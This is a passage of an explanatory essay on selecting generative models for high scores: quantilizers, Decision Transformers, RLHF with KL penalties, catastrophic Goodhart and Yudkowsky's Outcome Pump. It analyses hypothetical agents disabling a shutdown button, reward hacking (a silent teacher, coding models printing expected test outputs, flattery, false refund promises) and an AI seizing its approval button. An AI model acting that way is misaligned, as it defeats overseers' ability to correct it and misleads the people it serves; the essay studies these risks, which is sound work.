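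Conditioning on a high percentile of recorded scores differs from quantilizing, because a quantilizer ranks actions by their expected results, while recorded scores also reflect luck. In the gambling game, the top third of actions by expected reward is the safe action, which earns 1. The agent took the large gamble in half of the top third of games by actual reward, and a policy that copies those games loses 2.58 on average, which is worse than choosing at random.

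Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied when quantilizing beats its alternatives. Carey splits true performance into the score that the agent receives and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive, and the demonstrators lose at most k to it on average, then

average true performance ≥ average score − k / q

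If the hidden part can also be a large benefit, the guarantee no longer holds. The demonstrations could then look harmless on average only because large benefits offset rare disasters, and the top fraction by score could contain the disasters without the benefits.

Carey tested this in three simulated games by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations. Each score was a poor proxy for the real goal, such as how far a hopping robot leaned forward. The maximisers exploited the score in all three games. One leaned until it fell over, and another trapped a pinball between two bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in every game, but only the strictest one in the hopping game, which copied the top 1% of demonstrations, clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two games, quantilizing did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee applied only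 in pinball, so it is little help in predicting which method will do well in practice.

### Asking for more than anyone has achieved

Hubinger and colleagues say one advantage of Decision Transformers is that the user can request an exact level of reward instead of as much as possible. They also warn that a careless user could request a reward far above anything in the data, and that this makes Decision Transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when used carelessly.

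A commenter on Douglas's post explains how this could go wrong with the button. Suppose the supervisor has a 1% chance of pressing it at every step, and 1% of players disconnect it at the start. With the button connected, 37% of games last 100 steps, so if the user requests a score that takes that long, the model disconnects the button 2.7% of the time. Only about one connected game in 23,000 lasts 1,000 steps, so if the user requests a score that takes 1,000, a model that generalises correctly disconnects the button 99.6% of the time. Someone replied that an action which is unlikely to begin with might stay unlikely, and that how models generalise here is partly an empirical question.

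The evidence so far comes from small networks, which mostly don't generalise this well. In *Online Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) varied the target return for a simulated hopping robot. The actual return rose with the target up to a point, then stayed level even for targets far beyond the data. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024) reports that requesting twice the optimal return on a suite of control problems gave worse and "sometimes catastrophic results". The cause was poor control rather than a clever plan. Neither test shows what a model would do if it understood which obstacles were keeping it from a record score.

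### Unfamiliar situations

Marks's case also depends on the prior staying low in situations that the data don't cover. If the developer replaced the button with a spoken command that no recorded player ever heard, the model would have to extrapolate how people would react. If it assigned a 20% probability to people blocking the command, and the command came in half of all games, one round of conditioning would raise that probability to 33%.

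*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses this problem for an agent that maximises reward but is penalised, by KL divergence, for departing from a model of human behaviour. The model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, which spreads its probability over many hypotheses about how people act. After a simple event that has never happened before, the imitator still assigns some probability to people starting to follow a simple new policy. The agent can therefore switch to a simple policy that maximises reward and incur only a small penalty. More human data barely helps, because the safe amount of departure grows extremely slowly. This result applies most directly to exponential weighting, which Marks shows is equivalent to maximising reward with a KL penalty. Using a fixed target applies less optimisation pressure but relies on the same prior.

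Marks anticipated the objection that new inputs might produce new behaviour, and replied that the image generator DALL-E 2 still drew normal-looking pictures from gibberish and GPT-3 gave ordinary-sounding answers to nonsense questions. Marks called this weak evidence that a conditioned agent would at least behave predictably. But a new kind of off switch combined with a request for success favours unusual behaviour in a way that gibberish does not.

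### The online Decision Transformer

A developer can get past the limits of human data by letting the model act and training it on the results. Zheng and colleagues did this with the online Decision Transformer. Its memory starts with the best recorded trajectories. In each round, the agent attempts the task with a target of twice an expert's return, and the new attempt replaces the oldest trajectory in memory. The program relabels the attempt with the return it achieved, then trains the network on samples from the memory.

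On eight datasets of simulated walking and running, 200,000 steps of practice raised the average score by about 6 points, on a scale where an expert gets 100. Most of the gain came from one hopping dataset, where the score rose from 67 to 98.

Practice also weakened the user's control over the agent. Before practice, a lower target produced a lower return. Afterwards, the hopping robot performed almost the same for nearly any target, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network had converged on a single policy. This largely removed the advantage that Hubinger and colleagues saw in requesting an exact level of reward. They had separately warned that training a model on its own outputs may not preserve its original safety properties.

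Zheng and colleagues also tried moving percentile targets, similar to those that Marks prefers. These targets did worse than the fixed high target, though higher percentiles did better than lower ones. At least in this test, more cautious targets reduced performance.

Marks argues that retraining can still be safer than ordinary reinforcement learning if bad behaviour spreads slowly enough for people to notice and penalise it. One suggestion is to always draw half of the training data from the original human records, but this works only when disabling the button isn't too useful. With this mix, in the Shutdown Game with a 50% chance of shutdown, the rate at which the agent disables the button levels off at about 14% instead of approaching 100%. If the supervisor presses the button in 90% of games, the rate still climbs to about 89%.

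How quickly a conditioned agent finds new behaviour depends on its data. In *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) used a one-move problem whose action is a number between −1 and 1. The reward peaks at 0, but all the recorded actions lie near the two ends. The online Decision Transformer never found the peak. It learns which action goes with a given return, but not how the return would change if it adjusted the action slightly. A conventional method that estimates the value of each action found the peak quickly.

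Yan and colleagues also argue from theory that distant targets make retraining harder. They start from Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound, which divides by the probability of the requested return. When the possible returns are discrete, they show that the inverse of this probability grows at least with the square of the target, so the bound loosens. A looser bound doesn't prove that the agent does worse, but their experiments are consistent with the argument. On twelve walking and running datasets, the online Decision Transformer reached an average score of 55. Adding a small term that pushes actions towards higher estimated value raised this to 88. The difference was largest after training on random behaviour, where one running robot scored 2 without the extra term and 59 with it.

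Failing to find the peak is partly good for safety, because an agent that can't discover a better action is also slow to discover a harmful one. But these studies measured only scores. Marks proposed more direct tests, such as a small simulated garden where the agent can get the maximum score by putting a bucket on its head instead of watering the tomatoes. Researchers would record whether the agent starts using the bucket suddenly or hesitantly, and how many rounds of retraining it needs to do so.

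Developers have a strong incentive to add the value estimates. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) goes further than Yan and colleagues by training the model directly for reward during practice, without the relabelling or the imitation objective. Marks considered that option in 2022 and expected it to fix the performance problem but "probably ruin" the safety advantages.

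## Language models selected for high scores

Language-model developers routinely use the ordinary reinforcement learning that worried Marks, though usually with a penalty for moving away from the model that imitates people. They can also select for high scores in milder ways, by labeling the training text, drawing several answers and keeping the best, or fine-tuning on answers that succeeded. All of these are exact or approximate forms of conditioning. Their effects depend on how rare the requested score is and on what besides a good answer can get that score.

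### Labels in the training text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence of their training text for insults and threats. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence based on its score, and trained the network to predict the markers along with the text. To generate text, they gave the network the "good" marker and had it continue from there. This is in effect a Decision Transformer with only two possible returns.

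The average toxicity score of the generated text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011 in a small model of 124 million parameters. Adding the markers only in a final stage of training helped much less. The same classifier produced both the labels and the scores, so the test would have missed any offensive text that it overlooks.

The condition here is also mild. If 90% of sentences carry the "good" marker, conditioning on it can make a given sentence at most 1.11 times as likely as before.

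In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) labeled text to avoid by inserting a warning marker at random positions in unsafe passages. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on this data learned to predict the marker wherever the text was turning harmful. During generation, the program compares several candidate continuations, discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker, and keeps the most fluent of the rest.

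Maini and colleagues tested how well this lasted by fine-tuning their models on harmless school mathematics and then sending harmful requests. The models complied with about 8% of the requests if the marker had been in their data from the start, and with about 30% if developers had added it only during fine-tuning. Training only on the safest text raised compliance from 38.8% to 43.8%. Conditioning needs some bad examples, because a model can't learn which texts to avoid if its data contain none of them.

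### Keeping the best answers

In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n answers from the model, scores them all and outputs the highest. If no two answers tie, this multiplies the probability of each answer by

n × (share of answers that score lower)^(n − 1)

When the highest-scoring of 16 draws is selected, the best answer becomes 16 times as likely, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about three times as likely, and a median answer is almost never selected. The output comes from the top tenth 81% of the time. With n draws, no answer becomes more than n times as likely, as with a quantilizer that samples from the top 1/n. An exploit that occurs once in a million answers would therefore occur at most 16 times in a million with 16 draws.

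Fine-tuning on successful answers is a form of success conditioning. Russo lists several systems that use it, including DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used it to stabilise reinforcement learning. Because text generation is deterministic, there are no lucky draws to select for, unlike in the gambling game.

Luck can still affect the score when the model doesn't know the answer. Suppose it reasons soundly on 60% of multiple-choice questions, always getting those right, and guesses among four options on the rest. Guesses make up 40% of all its answers but only 14% of the correct ones. Training the model to imitate the correct answers teaches it the right letters for those questions. On new questions it can imitate only the habit of guessing, which is now rarer but still succeeds one time in four.

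### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to earn a high predicted reward while staying close to the base model it started from. If r(x) is the reward for a text x, π₀ is the base model and π is the model in training, the objective is

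J(π) = E[r(x)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

where

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(x) × log(π(x) / π₀(x))

The coefficient β controls how heavily training penalizes departures from the base model. If β were zero, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would be a problem even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because people want a model that can write more than one text.

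With the penalty, the optimum is the base model multiplied by an exponential of the reward:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this definition for the reward:

r(x) = β × log(π\*(x) / π₀(x)) + β × log Z

Substituting this into the objective cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest at π = π\*.

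*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory. But if part of the trajectory is random, the agent may be unable to reach this optimum, because it would have to change the odds of the random events, as in Levine's uncorrected method.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the strength of the evidence that a text is what the developer wants, and π\* is the posterior. On this interpretation, reinforcement learning and discarding unacceptable samples as the model writes are two ways to approximate the posterior. A system can then fail because the developer specified the wrong posterior or because training approximated it badly.

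Suppose a model gives three kinds of reply. Plain replies have a reward of 0, careful ones 2, and flattering ones 5, because the reward model overrates flattery:

| β | Plain | Careful | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 41% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 19% | 78% |

Lowering β from 2 to 1 nearly doubles the share of careful replies. Lowering it again mostly produces flattery.

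We can also get these numbers by conditioning on an event. If a judge accepts each reply with probability exp((r − 5)/β) and rejects the rest, the accepted replies have exactly the distribution in the table. The judge accepts about one reply in ten when β is 2, but only about one in 780 when β is 0.5, and 78% of the replies accepted at 0.5 are flattering. Using a low penalty therefore amounts to conditioning on a rare event, which loosens the improbability bound.

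In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks describes how a Decision Transformer could sample from the same distribution. The program draws a target reward with probability proportional to its frequency multiplied by exp(reward), then conditions on that target.

Repeated conditioning also fits the formula. k rounds produce the optimum for a reward of log(success rate) with β = 1/k, so twenty rounds correspond to β = 0.05.

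Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why the average reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The same pattern appears in a simple case where rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The optimum for each β then raises the average reward by σ × √(2 × KL). Real training may not follow these optima, so this is at most a partial explanation.

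### Properties of the text and effects in the world

A condition such as "contains no insults" concerns the text itself, so every text that satisfies it has the property the developer asked for. But a condition such as "the customer writes back satisfied" concerns the text's effect on the reader, and any text that has this effect satisfies the condition, however it produces it.

Suppose a customer-service model solves the customer's problem in 60% of its replies, and 50% of those customers are satisfied. In another 1% of replies, it promises a refund that the company won't pay, which satisfies 95% of those customers for the moment. The remaining 39% of replies satisfy 20% of the customers who receive them. One round of conditioning on satisfaction raises the share of false promises from 1% to 2.5%, and ten rounds raise it to 91%.

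If the developer had instead conditioned on replies that correctly explain how to fix the problem, false promises would have failed the test no matter how often the training was repeated. But a program can't easily check whether an explanation is correct, whereas satisfaction is easy to record.

When scores depend on effects in the world, selecting for high scores again selects for luck. Some customers gave high scores because they were already in a good mood, and the model can't reproduce that mood in the next customer.

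A reward model falls between the two kinds of condition. Its score depends only on the text, but it is trained to predict whether people will approve, so a text that would mislead people into approving can score well. Similarly, a coding model rewarded for passing tests could write a correct program, or one that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected results.

### A teacher who stops talking

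Cohen and colleagues tested such an effect in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They had the language model Mixtral write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and trained the teacher's side by reinforcement learning. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply sounded. Instead of penalizing KL divergence from the base model, the researchers capped its total over the whole conversation at either 10 or 20 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

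With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The sentiment classifier scored each empty reply 0.5, or neutral. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the 256-token limit. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

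Conditioning on an event of probability p produces a KL divergence of log(1/p), so 10 nats is enough to condition on anything the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. The trained teacher therefore probably diverged more from real teachers than from the base model's imitation of them.

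KL divergence doesn't work like an ordinary distance, so a policy can be close to a model that is close to human behavior and still be far from human behavior. Suppose people never take some action, but a model of them gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The divergence from people to the model is only about 0.001, and a policy that copies the model has a divergence of zero from it. Yet the divergence from that policy to people is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what people never do. Training a predictor keeps the first divergence small and the KL penalty controls the second, but safety depends on the third.

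Most of the teacher's KL divergence from the base model came at the start of the conversation. Once the transcript contained a few empty turns, the base model also assigned high probability to more of them, so staying silent added little divergence. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was no less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats it was more frequent. Spreading the same budget over more tokens lowers the average divergence per token, so a developer who monitors only that average might conclude that the model had stayed closer to normal.

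Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about human behaviour assigns, so it never takes an action that one of them gives zero probability. These probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. They prove that, if the true description of human behaviour is among the hypotheses, staying close to this imitator means staying at least as close to people. Nobody has an efficient way to build one, so they couldn't test the idea.

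### Errors with light and heavy tails

The flattering replies did well because the reward model overrated them. Goodhart's law, in its usual wording, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, ask how much damage such errors do when the selection is strong. They write the score as

score = true value + error

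and assume that the error is independent of the value. They then condition on a score of at least t and calculate the average true value of what remains.

The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is light-tailed if its probability falls at least exponentially with its size, as in a normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if the probability falls more slowly than any exponential. In the table below, the true value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The light-tailed error has the same distribution. The heavy-tailed error is never negative and exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)³:

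| Minimum score | Average true value, light-tailed error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

Mild selection for high scores raises the average value of the answers whether errors are normal or heavy-tailed, but stronger selection keeps raising it only when errors are normal. With normal errors, the most likely way to score 10 is to combine a value of about 5 with an error of about 5. An error of 10 alone is far less likely, so selecting for the score also selects for value. With heavy-tailed errors, one huge error is much more likely than a moderate error combined with an unusually good answer. Selecting for very high scores then selects almost entirely for error, and the average value returns to that of an unselected answer.

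Thomas and Kwa call this catastrophic Goodhart. A commenter objected that ending up no better off than at the start is not a catastrophe. Thomas and Kwa replied that a model no better aligned than its base model would be a bad outcome for a developer.

A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the score is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence close to zero. With the heavy-tailed error above, about one answer in a billion has an error over 1,000. Raising that rate to one in a thousand adds at least 1 to the average score, with a divergence of only 0.013 nats. Giving answers with errors over a million at a rate of one in a million adds just as much, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. The formula for the optimum also fails, because Z is infinite for a heavy-tailed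 reward.

If the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the average true value grows without limit as the penalty is weakened.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers by a Llama chat model followed a roughly normal distribution. Random strings of tokens gave a less clear result for one of the reward models. The researchers also searched for strings with very high scores. Giving the best string they found as 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to be the main danger in these two models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

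But earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues had found that true quality rises and then falls as a model trains against a reward model. If errors are light-tailed, something else has to explain the fall, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true quality. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post had made the same objection: smiling faces are normally a sign of happy people, but not in a world that contains more artificial faces than real ones.

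Even a small dependence between error and true value can matter. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the value is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 for answers with a value between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The measure is perfectly accurate for the best answers, yet strong selection almost never finds them, because a very high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error. As selection gets stronger, the average true value of the selected answers should approach 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because answers at the top of the middle range need the smallest errors to reach a high score. With either limit, the average stops growing, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit.

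Limiting chi-squared divergence works better than limiting KL divergence. According to a comment on the post, Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors proved in 2025 that the gap between proxy and true reward stays bounded if the two are sufficiently correlated under the base policy and the chi-squared divergence from that policy is limited. In the example of one answer in a billion, the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000, while the KL divergence is 0.013. By Russo's theorem, one round of success conditioning stays within a chi-squared limit, so it cannot exploit rare errors in this way. The comment adds that the limit is restrictive and useful mainly when the base policy is already capable.

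### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

These results describe which answers become more likely, but quite different computations could produce the same answers. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the idea that RLHF produces a predictive model that applies a particular condition to its pre-trained distribution. The rival view is that training produces an agent that pursues high reward or some other goal, possibly while deceiving its developers. If the conditioning hypothesis is true, developers can make the model safer by choosing a safer condition, but if training has produced an agent, changing the condition may only change how the agent pursues its goal.

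Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which training could turn a predictor into an agent. First, a model has to represent how people plan in order to predict them. When the developer rewards helpfulness, training might keep this planning machinery, use it directly to choose the model's words, and discard the rest of the predictor. Second, an agent might be simpler than a conditioned predictor. A condition given in a prompt takes up no space in the network's weights, but a condition learned through RLHF has to be stored there. A complicated condition might take more space than a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what will earn reward in each situation.

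They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. It is more likely to hold if the result of training depends strongly on the starting point, because the starting point is a predictor. They suggest adding a KL penalty or mixing ordinary prediction into the training, so that the network must still be able to predict text in general.

The Bayesian formula gives the hypothesis only limited support. It identifies the distribution that the training objective favours, but training may not reach that distribution. A network that works out what the scorer rewards could also match the distribution on every training prompt and then behave differently on a new one.

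In the comments on their post, Thomas and Kwa note that in Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality rose and then fell at the same relative rate under reinforcement learning as under conditioning. They take this as a reason to expect training to do about as well as conditioning unless someone shows otherwise. But the comparison covers scores on familiar kinds of prompt, where a conditioned predictor and an agent could get similar scores.

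In 2025, Maini and colleagues tested how deep the effects of fine-tuning go. One model with ordinary pre-training completed 44% of harmful prompts. After safety fine-tuning it complied with almost none, but after further fine-tuning on school mathematics it complied with 38.8%. This is consistent with the original distribution still being there and safety training having only shifted the condition. However, the 44% figure comes from a different style of prompt. The result also may not carry over to large assistants trained heavily on outcomes, because this model was small and its safety training consisted of imitating examples rather than reinforcement learning.

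Reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designer didn't intend, is expected whether a model is an agent or a predictor, so it doesn't show that the model is an agent. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher could equally be a planner that worked out how the sentiment classifier treats an empty reply or a predictor under a condition that silent conversations satisfy unusually well. A coding model that prints the expected test results can be explained in the same two ways.

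Changing the reward would help to distinguish a habit from planning for reward. Suppose a developer tells the trained teacher that empty replies now score zero. A teacher that had only acquired a habit of silence would probably stay silent until it was retrained, whereas one that planned for reward would start talking. The test isn't decisive, because a good predictor might also predict that a teacher with those instructions would talk. Stronger evidence of planning would be a model finding, without further training, an exploit that its base model almost never produces. Under the improbability bound, conditioning can make a rare behaviour common only if the condition is at least comparably rare.

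Heavy training on outcomes also weakens this test. If a developer measures the KL penalty each round from the latest model instead of the original one, ten rounds at a β of 1 have the same optimum as one round at a β of 0.1. Formally, the result is still the pre-trained distribution under a condition. But the condition may be so rare that the bound no longer rules anything out, and the model could then be as dangerous as a maximiser on the tasks it was trained for, whichever view is right. The remaining dispute is over how it would behave on tasks unlike those.

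## The Outcome Pump: a thought experiment about specifying only the result

An older thought experiment uses a device that has no goals and only conditions on an outcome, so the question of whether training has produced an agent doesn't arise. Yudkowsky (2007) calls this device the Outcome Pump in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified result occurs. If the user specifies heads and tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads.

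The user in the story is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is inside. The device can't take instructions in English but can match shapes, so the user shows it a photograph of her and defines the wish by her distance from the centre of the building. The farther away she gets, the lower the chance of a reset. The gas main then explodes, and the blast throws her shattered body away from the building.

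### Resetting time as conditioning

The device changes the probability of each future as follows:

P(future with the device) ∝ P(future) × (1 − reset probability)

If the reset probability is 0 when the result occurs and 1 when it doesn't, this is exact conditioning on the result. Probabilities in between only shift the odds. In Yudkowsky's example, a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails changes the odds from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails.

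Suppose the user asks only for the mother to be out of the building within 20 minutes, and then adds that she must be alive, and then unhurt. Out of a million such fires without the device, the numbers that satisfy each wish might be:

| Route | Out | Out and alive | Out, alive and unhurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rescuer carries her out | 200,000 | 190,000 | 120,000 |
| She gets out by herself | 40,000 | 38,000 | 20,000 |
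| An explosion throws her out | 1,000 | 20 | 1 |
| Total | 241,000 | 228,020 | 140,001 |

In the other 759,000 fires she stays inside. Dividing each number by the total of its column gives the probabilities with the device:

| Route | Out | Out and alive | Out, alive and unhurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 83.0% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| Escape | 16.6% | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| Explosion | 0.4% | 0.009% | 0.0007% |

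Adding "alive" keeps 95% of the futures that satisfied the first wish and makes an explosion about 47 times less likely. Adding "unhurt" keeps only 61% of the remaining futures. Without the device, the full wish comes true in 14% of fires, compared with 24% for the first wish.

The longer wish still leaves a lot out. She could be "alive" but severely burned, and "unhurt" doesn't cover her state of mind or what happens to anyone else. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be acceptable if a monster carried her out and traumatised her, or if the family dog fetched a fireman and was then killed by a car.

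Extra clauses can even make an unmentioned harm more likely. Suppose a firefighter dies in 5,000 of the million fires, and the mother comes out unhurt in all of those. With the first wish, the firefighter dies 2.1% of the time. With the full wish this rises to 3.6%, because the clauses discard other futures but keep these. (The improbability bound rises for the same reason.)

Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A device that shared all of the user's judgement would be safe, but the user wouldn't need to make a wish.

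### Why the building explodes

With these numbers, even the first wish rarely causes an explosion. But the user in the story asked for distance, and the result then depends on how steeply the reset probability falls. Suppose a rescue or an escape leaves the mother 40 metres from the centre of the building, an explosion throws her 100 metres, and otherwise she stays at the centre:

| Chance of keeping a future | Rescue or escape | Explosion | Still inside |
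|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 20 metres | 55% | 2% | 43% |
| Rises tenfold every 20 metres | 19% | 80% | 1% |

The gentle version often fails to get her out. The steep version nearly always succeeds, but mostly by blowing up the building, because 60 extra metres multiply the explosion's weight by 1,000. Marks was nervous about the same kind of exponential weighting.

The device also has an Emergency Regret Button. Whatever the wish, if the user presses the button, the device resets with a probability of nearly 1, so it should avoid outcomes the user would regret enough to press it. In the story, a burning beam crushes the user just as they start to reach for the button.

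The regret button fails because the device conditions on nobody pressing it, which is also what happens if the user is dead. Suppose one explosion in 50 leaves the user unable to press the button, and the user presses it after all the others. Under the steep wish, the button helps by cutting the chance of an explosion from 80% to about 7%, but the user is dead or helpless in every explosion that remains. Conditioning on a high score similarly favoured a disconnected button in the Shutdown Game. The regret button also doesn't prevent harm that the user never discovers or discovers too late.

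### Jose's reply about likely routes

Arun Jose's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) compares a generative model to an outcome pump weighted by the world as it is now. Such a model favours a rescue over an explosion because a rescue is more likely. For the same reason, it favours buying paperclips in a shop over less likely ways of getting them.

This is a good reply to the claim that a wish must contain an entire morality. Firefighters already try not to burn or frighten the people they rescue, so the prior supplies much of what the wish leaves out, as it does with Marks's vases.

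A commenter on Yudkowsky's post applied the same argument to the device. The commenter argued that rescues are far more common than explosions that throw people out of buildings, so the device should usually produce a rescue, and "only wishes with very low prior probability are unsafe". The commenter contrasted a wish for the mother to be more than 100 metres away in 20 minutes, which would probably save her, with a wish for the same distance in five seconds.

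Jose's reply holds when

P(ordinary route and result) > P(strange route and result)

For "out of the building within 20 minutes", the left side is 240 times the right. For 100 metres in five seconds it is practically zero, because no rescuer can carry anyone that fast. Suppose an explosion throws her that far in one fire in ten million. The device can also break, which Yudkowsky says will happen before any result that is too unlikely. If it breaks once in a hundred million fires and the resets then stop, the probabilities are:

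| Wish | Explosion | Broken device |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres away in five seconds | 91% | 9% |
| The same, and alive | 1% | 99% |

The second row assumes that one in a thousand people survives such a blast. Adding "alive" to the easy wish was useful and had little downside, but here the device usually breaks and the mother stays in the fire.

Jose gives a similar warning, borrowed from the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Someone with a time machine resolves to alter any slip of paper from the future that has the wrong password. The only consistent history should then be one where the slip has the right password. But a history where the slip reads "Do not mess with time" might also be consistent, if the message frightens the person into giving up, and it may be simpler.

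### What the device samples from

Other commenters questioned whether the Outcome Pump would favour ordinary routes. One argued that it would sample from physics, "a bizarre inhuman distribution", and might favour whatever required the smallest movement of particles, so a small disturbance that starts a chain reaction in the building could be more likely than an early fire engine. Another replied that corrupting the device's sensors or nudging a firefighter's brain might require even less movement. If these commenters are right, the fault would lie in the machine's strange sampling rather than in the wish.

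Nobody settled the physics, but the discussion shows that how likely an outcome is depends on what the device or model holds fixed. A device that only replays events from the moment of the wish can't change whether somebody had already called the fire brigade. If nobody had called, and rescues are therefore ten times rarer, the first wish leads to an explosion 1.6% of the time instead of 0.4%.

A predictive model with no information about the call can instead generate a past in which a neighbour made one. This story is more ordinary, but it is less useful to someone standing outside the building, who can't go back and make the call. The model has selected for a fact that was settled before the request, as it did when a user asked for the expert trader's profits.

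### Bad results, bad routes and rare results

People who cite the thought experiment often run together three complaints, which need different remedies.

A result is badly specified if it can occur without giving the user what they wanted. "Out of the building" is neither rare nor strange, yet the mother is hurt or dead in 42% of the futures that satisfy it. The commenter's rule about improbable wishes goes too far, because a wish for a likely result can still cause ordinary harm. Adding "alive" and "unhurt" removes this harm but makes the specified result less likely.

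An unspecified route can cause harm even when the result is exactly right. Describing the mother's condition more precisely wouldn't prevent the firefighter's death. The user would also have to put conditions on the route, such as requiring that everyone involved survives. Yudkowsky treats routes and results as one problem because people care about everything that happens on the way to a result, and nobody can picture every route in advance.

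Finally, even if the user describes the result and the route perfectly, they may be so rare that the device is more likely to break than to deliver them. A dialogue in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* makes a related point about AI systems that only write plans. One speaker says that the danger comes from the difficulty of searching for a plan, and that people wrongly attribute it to the AI deciding and acting. If working plans are rare under the prior, asking for a written plan is asking for a rare result, no matter who carries out the plan.

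A forecast avoids the first and last of these problems. The user names no result, so they can't specify it badly, and there is no small probability to divide by. The forecast doesn't specify a route either, but it doesn't select for harmful ones. In the forecast, the firefighter's death keeps its original probability of 0.5%, but the mother probably stays inside.

The same is true of a single what-if forecast, such as what will happen if the user calls the fire brigade. But a program that carries out whichever action is forecast to take the user's mother farthest from the building has the same bad specification, and it may ignite the gas main if that is one of its options.

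### Language models as judges of a wish

The user in the story had to describe the wish with photographs and distances, but a user today could describe the whole situation to a language model and ask which futures are acceptable. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this makes part of the alignment problem easier than Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had suggested.

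Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from providing a usable function that rates outcomes by them. An AI could understand what people value and still lie about it or stay silent. But GPT-4 would tell users which outcomes were good or bad, and Barnett thought it did so nearly as reliably as an average person. A later model could then serve as that rating function.

According to Barnett, MIRI answers that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, and that GPT-4's understanding of them is no evidence that it cares. Barnett agrees that understanding values and caring about them are separate problems, but says MIRI had presented both as hard. One example is a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the broom a fairly realistic picture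 of AI and explained that Mickey's instructions had left out other things Mickey cared about.

Yudkowsky added a clarification to his post in May 2024 and defended it in the comments. He says the post makes only the narrow point that simple physical conditions can't express what a person wants, and that it concerns how complex the values inside an AI would have to be. A perfect judge outside the AI wouldn't make those values simpler. The judge would also have to exist physically, and if it were a person pressing a button, an AI might drug the person or build a robot to seize the button.

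Barnett replied that he doesn't dispute the parable, only the broader lesson people drew from it. He expects supervisors to stay in control, partly because judging an answer tends to be easier than producing one.

Because the Outcome Pump has no values, the result doesn't depend on whether it cares, but it still depends on the quality of the judge. Suppose the judge is a language model that approves every good future and one in a thousand bad ones. Out of a million fires, the full wish for the mother comes true in about 140,000. The judge keeps all of those and about 860 of the others, so only 0.6% of the futures it keeps are mistakes. This supports Barnett, because a good but imperfect judge could replace a long list of clauses.

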